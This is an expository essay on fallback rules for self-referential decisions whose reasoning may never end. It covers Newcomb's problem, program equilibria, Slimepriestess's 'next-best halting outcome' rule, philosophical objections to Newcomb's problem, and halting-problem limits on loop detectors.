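# Fallback rules for decisions whose reasoning never ends

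## What does it mean for a decision to loop, and what would a fallback rule do?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on its own act and partly on things outside its control. In textbook cases, those things don't change as the agent deliberates. The chance of rain, for example, is the same whatever a walker decides about an umbrella. In some decisions, however, another party forecasts what the agent will do and acts on the forecast, so the agent has to forecast a forecaster who is forecasting the agent. A penalty taker who expects the goalkeeper to dive left will shoot right. If the goalkeeper has anticipated that, she should shoot left, but the goalkeeper may have anticipated that too, and no step in this reasoning gives her a reason to stop there.

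A fallback rule is an instruction for such a case. The agent tries its ordinary reasoning first. If that seems unable to reach an answer, the agent stops deliberating and performs an act it chose beforehand.

The trouble arises because the agent is part of the situation it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of such agents, starts with a man playing a video game. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to results, without thinking about himself. An agent inside its environment can't do this, because the environment may contain copies of the agent or reliable predictions of it. Most of the discussion of what such an agent should do focuses on two small problems.

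### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The agent may take only box B or take both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left box B empty if it forecast that the agent would take both.

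| | Forecast: only box B | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that Robert Nozick presented the problem to philosophers in 1969 as a conflict between two standard principles. Dominance favours taking both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. Expected utility, on its usual reading, weights each payoff by its probability given the act. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000*p* on average, and taking both is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*p*. Taking one box is therefore better when *p* exceeds 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. Philosophers still disagree about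 which principle to follow when the two conflict.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls these payoffs the temptation (3), the reward (2), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). Only their order matters unless a player acts at random, in which case the size of the gaps between them matters too. Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and two players who both see this get 1 each, when they could have had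 2 each by cooperating.

### Best responses and fixed points

An agent's best response is the act that leads to the best outcome for it, given what it expects others to do or to have done. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response whether the other player cooperates or defects. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the best response to either forecast if the agent treats the contents of box B as settled.

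The agent's reasoning can be written as a function that takes a forecast of the agent's act and returns the act the agent would choose if it believed the predictor had made that forecast. A fixed point of this function is a forecast that comes true, as when the input "both boxes" returns "both boxes". A predictor who is never wrong and knows how the agent responds has to forecast a fixed point, because the agent would respond to any other forecast by doing something different from what was forecast.

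With two available acts, there are only four such functions. Two are constant, meaning the agent does the same act regardless of the forecast, and each of these has one fixed point. In the third, the agent does whatever the predictor forecasts, which gives two fixed points. In the fourth, the agent does the opposite of the forecast, so there are none.

Newcomb's problem does not by itself make reasoning endless. An agent that gives its best response takes both boxes whatever the forecast, so the only fixed point is "both boxes", worth $1,000. The loop requires an agent that takes both boxes if it expects box B to be full, but only box B if it expects it to be empty, in the hope of getting it filled. This is the contrary function, the case for which *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) proposed a fallback to the next-best outcome.

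### Programs that read each other

Program games remove the vagueness of forecasting between two human players, which always leaves room to suspect that the loop comes only from loose talk. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. The programs can read each other's code, and each then outputs an action for its player.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the idea its standard form, though Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the central trick back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would like to keep his own space closed while the other shares, so the problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz proposes a program that compares its own text with the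 other player's program, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they differ. When both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by changing. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium because each program is a best response to the other.

Comparing texts always comes to an end, and Tennenholtz made sure of this by admitting only programs without loops. But the comparison is fragile. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) report in *Program equilibrium* that Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces in the source code make a program count as a different one. A player would like to write a program that responds to the other program's behaviour, such as "I cooperate if you do". The obvious way to find out how the other program behaves is to run it.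 But if the other program has the same design, it begins by running the first program, which begins by running the other, and no call ever returns.

Writers on program games have treated programs that fail to halt in different ways. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) leaves the payoffs undefined in that case and defines best responses only among programs that halt against one another. Oesterheld's note on compatibility allows failure to halt to be replaced by some default, "say, D", for defection. That default is a kind of fallback, though it is imposed by the rules of the game rather than chosen by the player.

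### Three failures that look alike

Three different conditions can lead to an endless chain of simulations. The chain looks the same in each case, with every program waiting for a result from the next while unfinished calls pile up.

In the worst case, no forecast of the decision comes true. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a simple example called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent chooses between a sure payment of 1/2 and a gamble. The gamble pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, picks the sure payment, and 0 otherwise. If the agent is certain that it will take the sure payment, it expects the gamble to pay 1 and so prefers the gamble. If it is certain that it will gamble, it expects the gamble to pay nothing and so prefers the sure payment. In this problem, no agent can know everything relevant, including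 its own choice, and also choose the better option without randomising. The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma if one program copies its opponent and the other does the opposite of what its opponent does, because each of the four combinations of acts violates one of the two instructions.

If both programs copy, there are too many answers rather than too few. Van der Hoek and his co-authors call an outcome coherent when every player's act meets the condition under which that player's program prescribes it. For two programs that each cooperate exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. The two mixed outcomes are not, because in each one a player cooperates with a defector. Coherence doesn't depend on payoffs, so it can't settle which of the two coherent outcomes to choose, even though mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection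 gives each player 1. Running the programs doesn't settle it either, because each needs the other's result before it can finish.

In the third condition, which is milder and easy to overlook, the question has an answer but the method used is a bad way to reach it. For example, two programs might each simulate the other to the end and then cooperate whatever the simulation shows. Mutual cooperation is the only consistent outcome, and a person reading the code can quickly see this because the last line doesn't use the simulation's result. But if the programs are run literally, they never reach that line.

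We can tell the three pairings apart by starting from a guess instead of a simulation. We guess an act for player 1, work out player 2's response, then player 1's response to that, and so on. When a copier is paired with a contrarian, player 1's act flips every round. Two copiers keep repeating the guessed act. Two programs that cooperate regardless settle on cooperation after one round. Nested simulation can't reveal these differences because it has no initial guess to start from.

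For simple enough programs, an agent could make this diagnosis before acting. Van der Hoek and his colleagues write strategies as finite decision trees, for which it is always possible to work out whether a coherent outcome exists. They also show that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning roughly that no known method solves every large case quickly. For programs of arbitrary complexity, an agent has no perfect test for when to give up, because no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for any program and any input whether the program ever stops. Particular loops can still be recognised, including very many that a sensible agent would meet.

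### The parts of a fallback rule

A fallback rule has to specify four things. The last column of the table gives them for the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner procedure | How the agent reasons first | Forecast your own choice, then take the option that pays more given the forecast |
| Detector | When the agent concludes that this reasoning has failed | The same forecast turns up a second time |
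| Designated act | What the agent does then | Take the sure payment |
| Reopening | Whether the agent may run the inner procedure again, now that it knows what it will do | No |

Detectors vary most. A check for repeated states, as in the table, works when the agent reasons in a small circle and keeps a record. Nested simulations never repeat a state, because each call is one level deeper than the last, so the simplest detector for them is a time limit. A time limit is crude because it also cuts off reasoning that is slow but would eventually end. An agent can also search for a proof and treat failure to find one as its signal. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. It looks for a proof that taking the five leads to more money, and takes the ten if it has found none when its time is up. Some rules need no detector. *Robust program equilibrium*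 (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability and otherwise simulates, so the chain of simulations eventually ends by chance.

Without the entry on reopening, the rule may achieve nothing. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that has fallen back on the sure payment now knows that it will take the sure payment. Given that knowledge, the inner procedure again calculates that the gamble is worth 1. If the agent may reconsider, it returns to the loop it just left.

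How much the fourth part has to do depends on which failure the agent is in. When no forecast comes true, a fallback has to override the inner procedure, because that procedure rejects every act once the agent is sure of performing it. The choice of designated act still matters. An agent that designates the sure payment gets 1/2, while one that designates the gamble gets 0 because its program has not picked the sure payment. The right choice is clear from outside, and the agent misses it only because it holds the forecast fixed while varying the act.

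When two programs copy each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with copying, and a fallback rule selects between them. In one example, each program simulates the other for up to a million steps, copies the result if it gets one, and cooperates if it doesn't. Every simulation contains another with the same step limit, so the outer simulation runs out of steps before the inner program returns a result. Both programs then cooperate and get 2 each. If both fall back on defection instead, they get 1 each. The selection works only if both programs have the same fallback. If one falls back on cooperation and the other on defection, the first gets 0 and the second gets 3, an outcome that copying could not justify.

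When an answer exists but the simulation fails to reach it, a fallback only shortens the work, provided that the designated act is the right one. If the two programs that cooperate regardless are given the same limit of a million steps, with cooperation as the designated act, they do what they were written to do, only sooner. If the designated act is defection, both programs defect when the limit runs out, and each player's payoff is 1 lower than under mutual cooperation. A better inner procedure, one that reads the code before running it, would have made the fallback unnecessary. An agent that can detect a problem only by a time limit cannot know that, because the limit runs out in the same way in all three cases.

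## What does the rule "take the next-best outcome that halts" recommend?

Slimepriestess presents the rule through an imaginary agent, Marion, who plays Newcomb's problem and can predict the predictor as well as the predictor can predict her. Marion starts with two clauses. If she predicts that both boxes hold money, she takes both, for $1,001,000. If she predicts that only box A holds money, she takes only box B. Under the second clause, she gives up the $1,000 in box A, hoping the predictor will have foreseen this and filled box B, which would let her take both.

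These two clauses send her round in a circle:

1. Suppose Marion is going to take both boxes. The predictor foresees that and leaves box B empty.
2. Marion works out that box B is empty. By her second clause, she will take only box B.
3. The predictor foresees that too, and fills box B.
4. Marion works out that both boxes hold money. By her first clause, she will take both, which is where she started.

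The circle is endless only if the two parties predict equally well. Slimepriestess adds that between real people, errors would build up with each round until one of them mispredicted the other.

Marion's third clause is the fallback. If following the first two clauses never halts, she takes only box B. When the reasoning in other problems doesn't halt, the post's more general rule is to "move on to the best outcome that doesn't" cause this. Since only computations can halt, the most natural reading is that an outcome qualifies if it can occur when the predictor has correctly forecast Marion's act.

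Newcomb's problem has four outcomes, and Marion considers them in order, starting with the best. The first, $1,001,000, doesn't qualify because she would have to take both boxes after the predictor had forecast only one. The next, $1,000,000, does qualify, so she stops there and takes only box B. The predictor can follow the same three clauses to the same conclusion, so it has filled box B and she gets the million.

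### The hitchhiker, the gum and the bear

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver will take a traveller stuck in a desert to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $100 when they arrive. Once she is in town she no longer needs him, so she has a reason not to pay, and a driver who foresees this leaves her in the desert. The post makes the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for his work on facial expressions, so the traveller, Marion, can't bluff. She will keep her money if she predicts a ride, and will pay if she predicts that he won't take her otherwise. The driver foresees that she won't pay and refuses, so she decides to pay, so he agrees, so she decides not to pay, and the reasoning repeats. Under the third clause, she gives up on the free ride and settles for the next-best outcome, a ride that costs $100.

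In the chewing-gum case, which decision theorists also call Solomon's problem, people who chew gum get throat lesions more often than others because a hidden condition causes both the lesions and the taste for gum. The gum itself does the throat some good. Marion chews if she predicts that gum reduces lesions and abstains if she predicts that it increases them. Nobody is predicting her choice, so her reasoning doesn't loop. The hard question in this case, whether she should avoid an act that would be bad news about her own health, doesn't come up because her conditions depend only on gum's effect on throats.

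Slimepriestess takes the last case from a blogger who writes as Ziz. An emperor likes to watch his bear chase captives, and would rather free a captive who refuses to run. Marion tells him that she will stand still and bare her neck. The emperor, who reads faces with 99 percent accuracy, decides that she is bluffing and opens the cage. She has a 25 percent chance of escaping if she runs and dodges between the trees. Slimepriestess argues that she should run, because the emperor has already made his prediction and she can't undo it by dying.

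| Case | Without the third clause | With the third clause |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Reaches no decision, so no settled payoff | Takes only box B and gets $1,000,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Reaches no decision, so no settled payoff | Pays $100 and gets out of the desert |
| Chewing gum, if gum reduces lesions | Chews and has fewer lesions | The same |
| Bear, already out of its cage | Runs, with a 25% chance of escape | The same |

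The last row involves a difficulty that is easy to miss. Assume the emperor is right 99 times in 100 whatever kind of captive he faces. A captive who would stand still survives 99 percent of the time, because he usually lets her go. A captive who would run survives about 26 percent of the time: 1 percent from the emperor's mistakes, plus a quarter of the remaining 99 percent. So a captive is better off being someone who would stand still, even though running is plainly better than standing once the bear is out.

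In this case, Marion's first two clauses are to stand if the emperor believes her and to run if he doesn't. She does whatever he predicts, so either prediction would come true, and an emperor who wants a chase can predict that she will run. He does predict this, and she runs, although Slimepriestess writes that he has predicted her incorrectly. The third clause would have picked the better of the two consistent outcomes, the one where he believes her and frees her. It never applies, because Marion knows which of the first two clauses to follow once she sees the bear.

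Slimepriestess distinguishes the cases by who ends the loop. Marion ends it in Newcomb's problem by settling on box B, and the emperor ends it in the bear case by making his prediction. But Newcomb's predictor has also finished before Marion chooses, and the hitchhiker's ride is over before the $100 is due. If a finished prediction frees Marion to do whatever is best from then on, she should take both boxes and keep the $100. A predictor who foresees that will leave her with $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and stranded in the desert in the hitchhiker case. Whether she can see the prediction doesn't explain the difference either. She can't see it in Newcomb's problem, where box B is opaque, but she can see it both in the bear case and as the hitchhiker, since she is sitting in the car. The post gives no principle by which she should both pay the driver and run from the bear.

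### Why box B, and why not $1,001,000?

The first of Slimepriestess's two reasons for the designated act is that it creates a Schelling point, an option that people can expect each other to choose without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea for situations such as two friends separated in a city who must guess where to meet. It fits Newcomb's problem badly because the predictor matches whatever Marion does, so the two of them aren't both guessing. If her third clause had named both boxes, the predictor would have matched that just as easily and she would have got $1,000, so the reason to name box B is its higher payoff.

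The second reason, which Slimepriestess gives in a reply to a commenter, is that Marion's ideal outcome is "gated behind an infinitely recursed function". The first two clauses test whether she can take both boxes and still get the million. Against a careless predictor who fills box B for everybody, she would discover that she can, and keep the extra $1,000. Against a good predictor, the test runs forever, so she gives up the extra $1,000 to secure the million. This is a better reason, but it explains only why she should stop pursuing the best outcome. As another commenter complained, it doesn't explain how she knows which act to fall back on.

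At the end of the post, Slimepriestess conjectures that an ideal decision theory could reliably win $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem. An agent gets that sum only by taking both boxes when the predictor has forecast that it will take one, so each win requires the predictor to be wrong. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100 about agents who take both boxes, such an agent wins $1,001,000 once in 100 tries and $1,000 in the rest. If an agent won $1,001,000 reliably, the predictor would be reliably wrong about it, which contradicts the problem's description of the predictor.

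The philosopher Terence Horgan, quoted in *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post on whether the problem could ever occur, puts the point in terms of what a player has the power to do. If the predictor never errs, the player knows before choosing that she will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. She therefore lacks the power to make the prediction false, and so to get $1,001,000. Horgan also gives the opposing argument that, because the contents are fixed, a player who can take both boxes can get $1,001,000 if box B is full. Even if that is right, it doesn't help the conjecture, because a player whom the predictor expects to take both boxes will rarely find box B full. Slimepriestess similarly says in the comments that Marion can't get more than $1,000,000 without losing the $1,000,000 through greed.

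### Does Newcomb's problem contain a loop?

Everything so far assumes that Marion's reasoning would never end. Shmi, a reader of Slimepriestess's post, objected that Newcomb's problem rules this out because it stipulates that the predictor can predict the agent. The problem concerns what the agent does, however she decides, and an agent who can foil the predictor falls outside it. Slimepriestess replied that Marion isn't trying to beat the predictor. Marion finds that the most she could do is cause an endless recursion, sees no gain in that, and takes box B, as the predictor expected.

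Shmi is right about the Marion who has only the first two clauses. Those clauses have no fixed point, so no predictor could be accurate about her, and she can't be a player in Newcomb's problem. The objection doesn't apply to the Marion who has all three clauses, because she always takes only box B and anyone who knows her rule can predict her. A defender can say that the third clause makes her meet the terms of the problem, but must then admit that the loop came from her first two clauses rather than from the problem.

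The blog post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* distinguishes cases where the problem description specifies how the other party behaves from harder cases, where several agents each want their decision to depend on how they predict that the others' decisions depend on theirs. It asks whether any general method resolves the regress in the harder cases. Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker specify the other party's behaviour, so Marion doesn't need to work out what the predictor is thinking. She can suppose, for each act, that the predictor has forecast it, and then compare the payoffs, which are $1,000,000 for taking only box B and $1,000 for taking both boxes. The same method has the hitchhiker pay. It needs no detector and gives the answers that Marion reaches only after her reasoning has failed.

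Other theories had reached these answers before Marion. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) treats the decision-maker as a computation whose result may be correlated with those of other computations, such as the predictor's. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and, like causal reasoning, chewing the gum in Solomon's problem. So Marion's success in these two cases is weak evidence for her rule. The rule would add more where the other party really is waiting to see what she will do, as when two programs simulate each other.

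### Is there a decision to make at all?

Some philosophers reject Newcomb's problem itself. *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (Slezak 2006) groups several of them under the name "no box" view, because they deny that either choice is right. If they are correct, a fallback rule can't give the right answer either, but what the rule can still do depends on which version of the view we accept.

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem. They begin with a player who faces the two boxes and has no belief that a prediction settled their contents. She should take both, because she has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. In Newcomb's problem, then, the player must believe that the contents depend on a prediction of how many boxes she will take. But this has to mean how many she will take in her actual circumstances, which include that belief.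 So she believes that the contents depend on a prediction of how many boxes she will take when she believes that the contents depend on a prediction of how many boxes she will take, and so on. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that the full description would be infinitely long, so no finite mind can grasp it. They say the only way to stop the regress is to let "how many boxes you will take" mean "two", which makes the answer trivial. They apply the argument to fallible predictors as well as perfect ones, and find a similar regress in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

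This regress starts earlier than Marion's. She understands the question but can't finish answering it, while Maitzen and Wilson think that nobody can finish stating it. On their view, her inner procedure has no problem to solve, so there is no ranking of outcomes and it is a mistake to call box B the next-best outcome. A person in front of two boxes would still have to do something, though. If she can't really hold the belief about the prediction, she seems to be in the position of the player at the start of the argument, whom Maitzen and Wilson advise to take both boxes. So if their view supports any fallback, it is probably the opposite of Marion's.

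A defender can answer that a prediction may concern one particular event. The question "How many boxes will Marion take at noon on Tuesday?" identifies a single act in a few words. Marion's beliefs on Tuesday may affect the answer, but nobody has to list them all to ask the question. The point is even clearer for programs, because the predictor has the text of Marion's program and the text of the problem, and both are finite. Running the program may take forever, but her third clause addresses that difficulty.

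Maitzen and Wilson have a second version of the argument for readers who would drop the predictor and speak only of probabilities, such as a high probability that box B is full given that the player takes only that box. This conditional probability is undefined if she has no chance of taking only box B. They argue that she will rationally give that act some chance only if she already accepts the conditional probability, and that she can accept it only if she already gives the act some chance. But two beliefs can depend on each other, and a player can consistently hold both or neither. As with two programs that copy each other, there is more than one consistent answer, and a fallback could select one.

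Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, agrees that the problem is circular but thinks that people understand it perfectly well. He compares it to the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Maitzen and Wilson had also mentioned the liar, as a sentence that perhaps only seems to mean something. Slezak objects that a meaningless sentence wouldn't produce a contradiction. His version for Newcomb's problem has two premises:

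- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Substituting the second into the first gives "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose". In Slezak's view, the demon only reflects the player's own choice and hides the fact that she is trying to outguess herself. If he is right, Marion's third clause could be convenient but couldn't be correct, because it escapes a contradiction without resolving it, much as someone might escape the liar paradox by deciding to call the sentence true.

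The weak point is the first premise, which restates Marion's first two clauses. Nothing in Newcomb's problem tells the player to do the opposite of the forecast, and the best response to either forecast is to take both boxes. If we replace the premise with "I choose only box B", the contradiction disappears. Slezak has shown that a contrary player and an infallible demon can't both exist, and Marion's third clause removes the contrary player. The second premise is also stronger than Slezak's own description of the problem, in which the demon is right 95 percent of the time.

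Slezak also suggests a laboratory version. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity that begins around 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer could use this signal to fill box B or leave it empty. He means this to show that it is futile to include a prediction of one's own behaviour in one's deliberation. If the set-up works as he describes, however, it also counts against the claim that there is nothing to choose. Every subject would go home with some amount of money, and one who had firmly settled on only box B beforehand would presumably go home with more than one who had settled on both boxes. Burgess's *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012) also defends the problem as legitimate, against Slezak and against Maitzen and Wilson.

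*Against Newcomb* instead argues that a player can't know she will act as predicted. To know this, she would have to know the prediction and the act, or know of some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism fixes her act whatever she thinks, she has no decision to make. If her thinking makes a difference, the post argues, she can't know in advance that the prediction will match. Programs seem to be a counterexample. Someone with two identical calculators knows that they will give the same answer to a sum she hasn't yet done. Similarly, Marion could know that the predictor has run an exact copy of her and that the copy's result will match hers, even though her deliberation produces her result.

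The same blogger's later post, *Newcomb's problem is incoherent* (2026), lists four assumptions that can't all hold: the player knows that the predictor is accurate, knows that she will do what she thinks best, knows which act that is, and doesn't know the prediction. If the first three hold, she can infer the prediction, so the fourth is false. A fallback rule clearly violates the fourth assumption, because once Marion has settled on box B, she can infer that the predictor forecast box B and that the million is there. A defender can accept this and drop the fourth assumption, because the problem requires only that the player can't see into the box when she starts to deliberate. But Marion then knows that she could take another $1,000.

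A more radical remedy is to forbid the circle from the start. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares a puzzle about choice to the liar paradox and proposes a principle of acyclicity, which he regards as part of the logic of rational choice rather than a patch for a few odd cases. A ban on cycles would rule out Marion's first two clauses, because they make her act depend on a forecast of that same act, and without them she would not need the third. But she would have to recognise the cycle before she started to reason.

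## Can an agent tell that its own reasoning will never end?

Marion may fall back on box B only if the rest of her reasoning never halts, so she needs some way to find out whether it will. Anon User, a commenter on Slimepriestess's post, objected that no general method can tell an infinite loop from a very long finite one, an objection based on Alan Turing's theorem that no program solves the halting problem. Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, point out that only half of the problem is hard. You can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but a program that is still running may yet stop, however long it has run.

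### Turing's argument in terms of agents

Suppose there were a perfect detector. We give it the text of an agent's program and a description of the decision the agent faces, and after a finite time it correctly reports either "decides" or "never decides". Using this detector as a component, we can write an agent called Spoiler, whose decision problem always comes with the text of some program attached. Spoiler takes two steps:

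1. It asks the detector whether the attached program would reach a decision if it faced this problem with its own text attached.
2. If the report is "decides", Spoiler starts counting and never stops. If the report is "never decides", Spoiler takes box B at once.

When Spoiler's own text is attached, the question in step 1 is about Spoiler's own situation. If the detector reports "decides", Spoiler counts forever and never decides, and if it reports "never decides", Spoiler takes box B, so either report is false. The rest of Spoiler is easy to write, so the perfect detector can't exist.

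A similar argument applies to a predictor that always finishes and is right about every agent. An agent could run that predictor on its own program and then do the opposite of the forecast. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one participant compares the predictor to a program that solves the halting problem and concludes that no such predictor is possible. Another denies that a player could act against the predictor's forecast.

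The comparison is sound, but Newcomb's problem doesn't presuppose a solution to the halting problem. Turing's argument rules out a single program that is right about all agents, while Newcomb's predictor only has to be right about the player in front of it. If that player is certain to decide within an hour, a fast enough predictor can run her program to the end and see what she chooses. Newcomb's problem does presuppose that players will reach a decision and that they can't run the predictor first and defy it. Marion needs a working fallback rule to meet the first requirement.

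### A rule that examines itself

Slimepriestess words the fallback as "I will execute this algorithm unless doing so produces non-halting states". If "this algorithm" includes the fallback itself, Marion is in the same position as Spoiler. Suppose that her inner procedure, which consists of her first two clauses, never halts against her predictor. The detector can then do one of three things:

- It reports that the whole rule never halts. Marion takes box B, so the rule has halted and the report is false.
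- It reports that the whole rule halts. Marion goes on with the inner procedure and never finishes, so this report is false too.
- It never reports anything. Marion waits forever, and the rule does fail to halt, but she never learns it.

The contradiction appears only in cases where Marion needs the fallback. When the inner procedure halts, as in the chewing-gum case, the report "the whole rule halts" is true and leads to no contradiction.

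The remedy is to have the detector examine only the inner procedure. If the detector reports that this procedure never halts, Marion abandons it and takes box B. The report remains true because her choice doesn't make the procedure halt.

This restriction has two drawbacks. The first is that the rule as a whole may never halt, because the detector itself might run forever. To be sure of acting, Marion needs a detector that always stops, and Turing's argument shows that such a detector must sometimes be wrong or give no verdict. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs of this kind, called deciders. Each decider is designed to detect a particular kind of endless behaviour, and it outputs HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Marion, unlike a mathematician, can't leave a case at UNKNOWN. She has to either carry on, and risk never deciding, or fall back,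 and risk abandoning reasoning that would have finished.

The other, less obvious drawback is that the detector's report, though true, is about a simpler agent than Marion. Marion's inner procedure is about a predictor who forecasts the whole of Marion, including her fallback, so the fallback gets back into the procedure through the predictor. To keep it out, the detector has to examine an imaginary encounter in which Marion has no fallback and the predictor is forecasting that version of her. The imaginary encounter is endless, but the real one ends because the real predictor can work out that Marion will end up taking box B.

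### Three workable detectors

The simplest detector is a time limit. Replying to Anon User, another commenter, Gunnar_Zarncke, suggested that Marion only has to settle whether her reasoning will halt in the time the problem gives her, not whether it will ever halt. Anon User answered that this was what they had meant by saying that a timeout can approximate the answer. Marion can easily settle the time-limited question by running the inner procedure and watching the clock. She can then follow a rule such as "if I haven't finished by noon, take box B" without claiming that her reasoning would never end, a claim that could turn out to be false.

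However, a deadline doesn't make self-examination safe. Consider the rule "if this whole rule won't finish by noon, take box B now". If the detector reports that the rule won't finish by noon, Marion takes box B immediately, so the rule does finish. If the detector reports that it will, Marion returns to the inner procedure and misses the deadline. Even with a deadline, the detector must examine only the inner procedure, not the whole rule.

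Calude and Stay use a toy machine with eight possible programs to show how the choice of limit affects errors. Two of the programs halt at the first step, four halt at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never halt. With a limit of five steps, a detector would declare six programs endless and be wrong about four of them. With a limit of sixteen steps, it would make no mistakes. A safe limit exists for programs of any given length, but no program can compute it for every length, since that would solve the halting problem.

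Calude and Stay prove that a weaker guarantee is possible. If we assume a suitable probability distribution over running times, we can compute a time limit after which the chance that a program will still halt is below any level we choose, such as one in a thousand. The guarantee depends on that assumption and applies to programs picked at random. Marion's predictor isn't a random program, and a rival who knows her limit might stall on purpose.

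The time limit also wrongly flags a finite calculation as endless when Marion and the predictor simulate each other. Suppose she allows herself 1,000 steps. She starts to simulate the predictor, which starts by simulating her, and after 1,000 steps she has no result, so she takes only box B. A predictor with enough time simulates all of this, sees her take only box B, and fills it. The simulation she gave up on would therefore have ended soon after her limit, though only because she had a limit. Raising it to a million steps makes no difference, because the predictor's calculation contains all of hers and always takes longer.

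A second kind of detector looks for repetition. If a process has no randomness or outside input and returns to an earlier complete state, it will repeat the same cycle forever. This works well when Marion writes down one forecast at a time, because she can stop as soon as "both boxes" comes up again. If she compares complete states, she never flags a process that would have ended.

The agent may still miss many lines of reasoning that never end, including nested simulations. A loop may also begin too late for anyone to see it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) studies Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape. One of these machines, with only five internal states, settles into a loop after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

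To catch nested simulations, Marion can look for a repeated call instead of a repeated state. As soon as the predictor in her simulation starts to simulate her on the same problem, she stops and takes box B. This takes two levels of simulation rather than 1,000 steps. But a repeated call is weaker evidence of endless reasoning than a repeated state is. A program might simulate its opponent with a step allowance that shrinks by one at each level, or with a small chance of acting immediately at each level. Both kinds of program call themselves repeatedly but eventually stop, so a check that ignores the allowance or the chance will wrongly flag them. Marion's check also wrongly flags the real predictor, for the same reason the time limit does. The simulated Marion would also have noticed the repetition, taken box B, and let the simulation finish.

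The third detector is a proof that the inner procedure loops. If Marion has no fallback, the proof is short. If the predictor's simulation of her returned an act, that act would have to differ from itself, which is the contradiction in Slezak's version of the problem. So the simulation never returns anything, and Marion can see this without running a single step. If her proof system is sound, it never proves that there is a loop when there isn't one, but even a correct proof won't help her if it relies on a wrong description of the predictor.

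Some loops never end, but the agent can't find a proof of that. One Turing machine with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been unable to settle the conjecture since 1742. If Marion's inner procedure waited for such a number, she would find no repeated state, because the numbers keep growing, and no known proof would help her. A time limit would fire, but nobody could tell her whether it had fired wrongly. Some loops can't be proved endless at all within a given system of proof. Blanchard, Briggs and their co-authors report that a machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does.

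| Detector | Endless reasoning it misses | Finite reasoning it wrongly flags | When it fires for Marion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None | Anything slower than the limit | When her steps run out |
| Repeated state | Loops that never return to an earlier state | None, if it compares complete states | When a forecast recurs in her list, but never in nested simulation |
| Repeated call | Loops in which every call is different | Repeated calls that a counter or chance would end | When the simulated predictor starts to simulate her |
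| Proof of looping | Loops with no proof it can find | None, if the proof system is sound | After a few lines of argument |

Work on Turing machines gives some idea of how far a combination of detectors can go. Blanchard and colleagues had to classify 181,385,789 five-state machines as halting or endless. They passed each machine through a series of deciders, which classified all but 13. Those 13 needed individual proofs, and the machine-checked proof for one of them is almost 7,000 lines long. The result provides a perfect time limit, because a five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and is still running after 47,176,870 steps will never halt. But they could establish this limit only after classifying every machine, so it couldn't have saved them the work. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for six-state machines.

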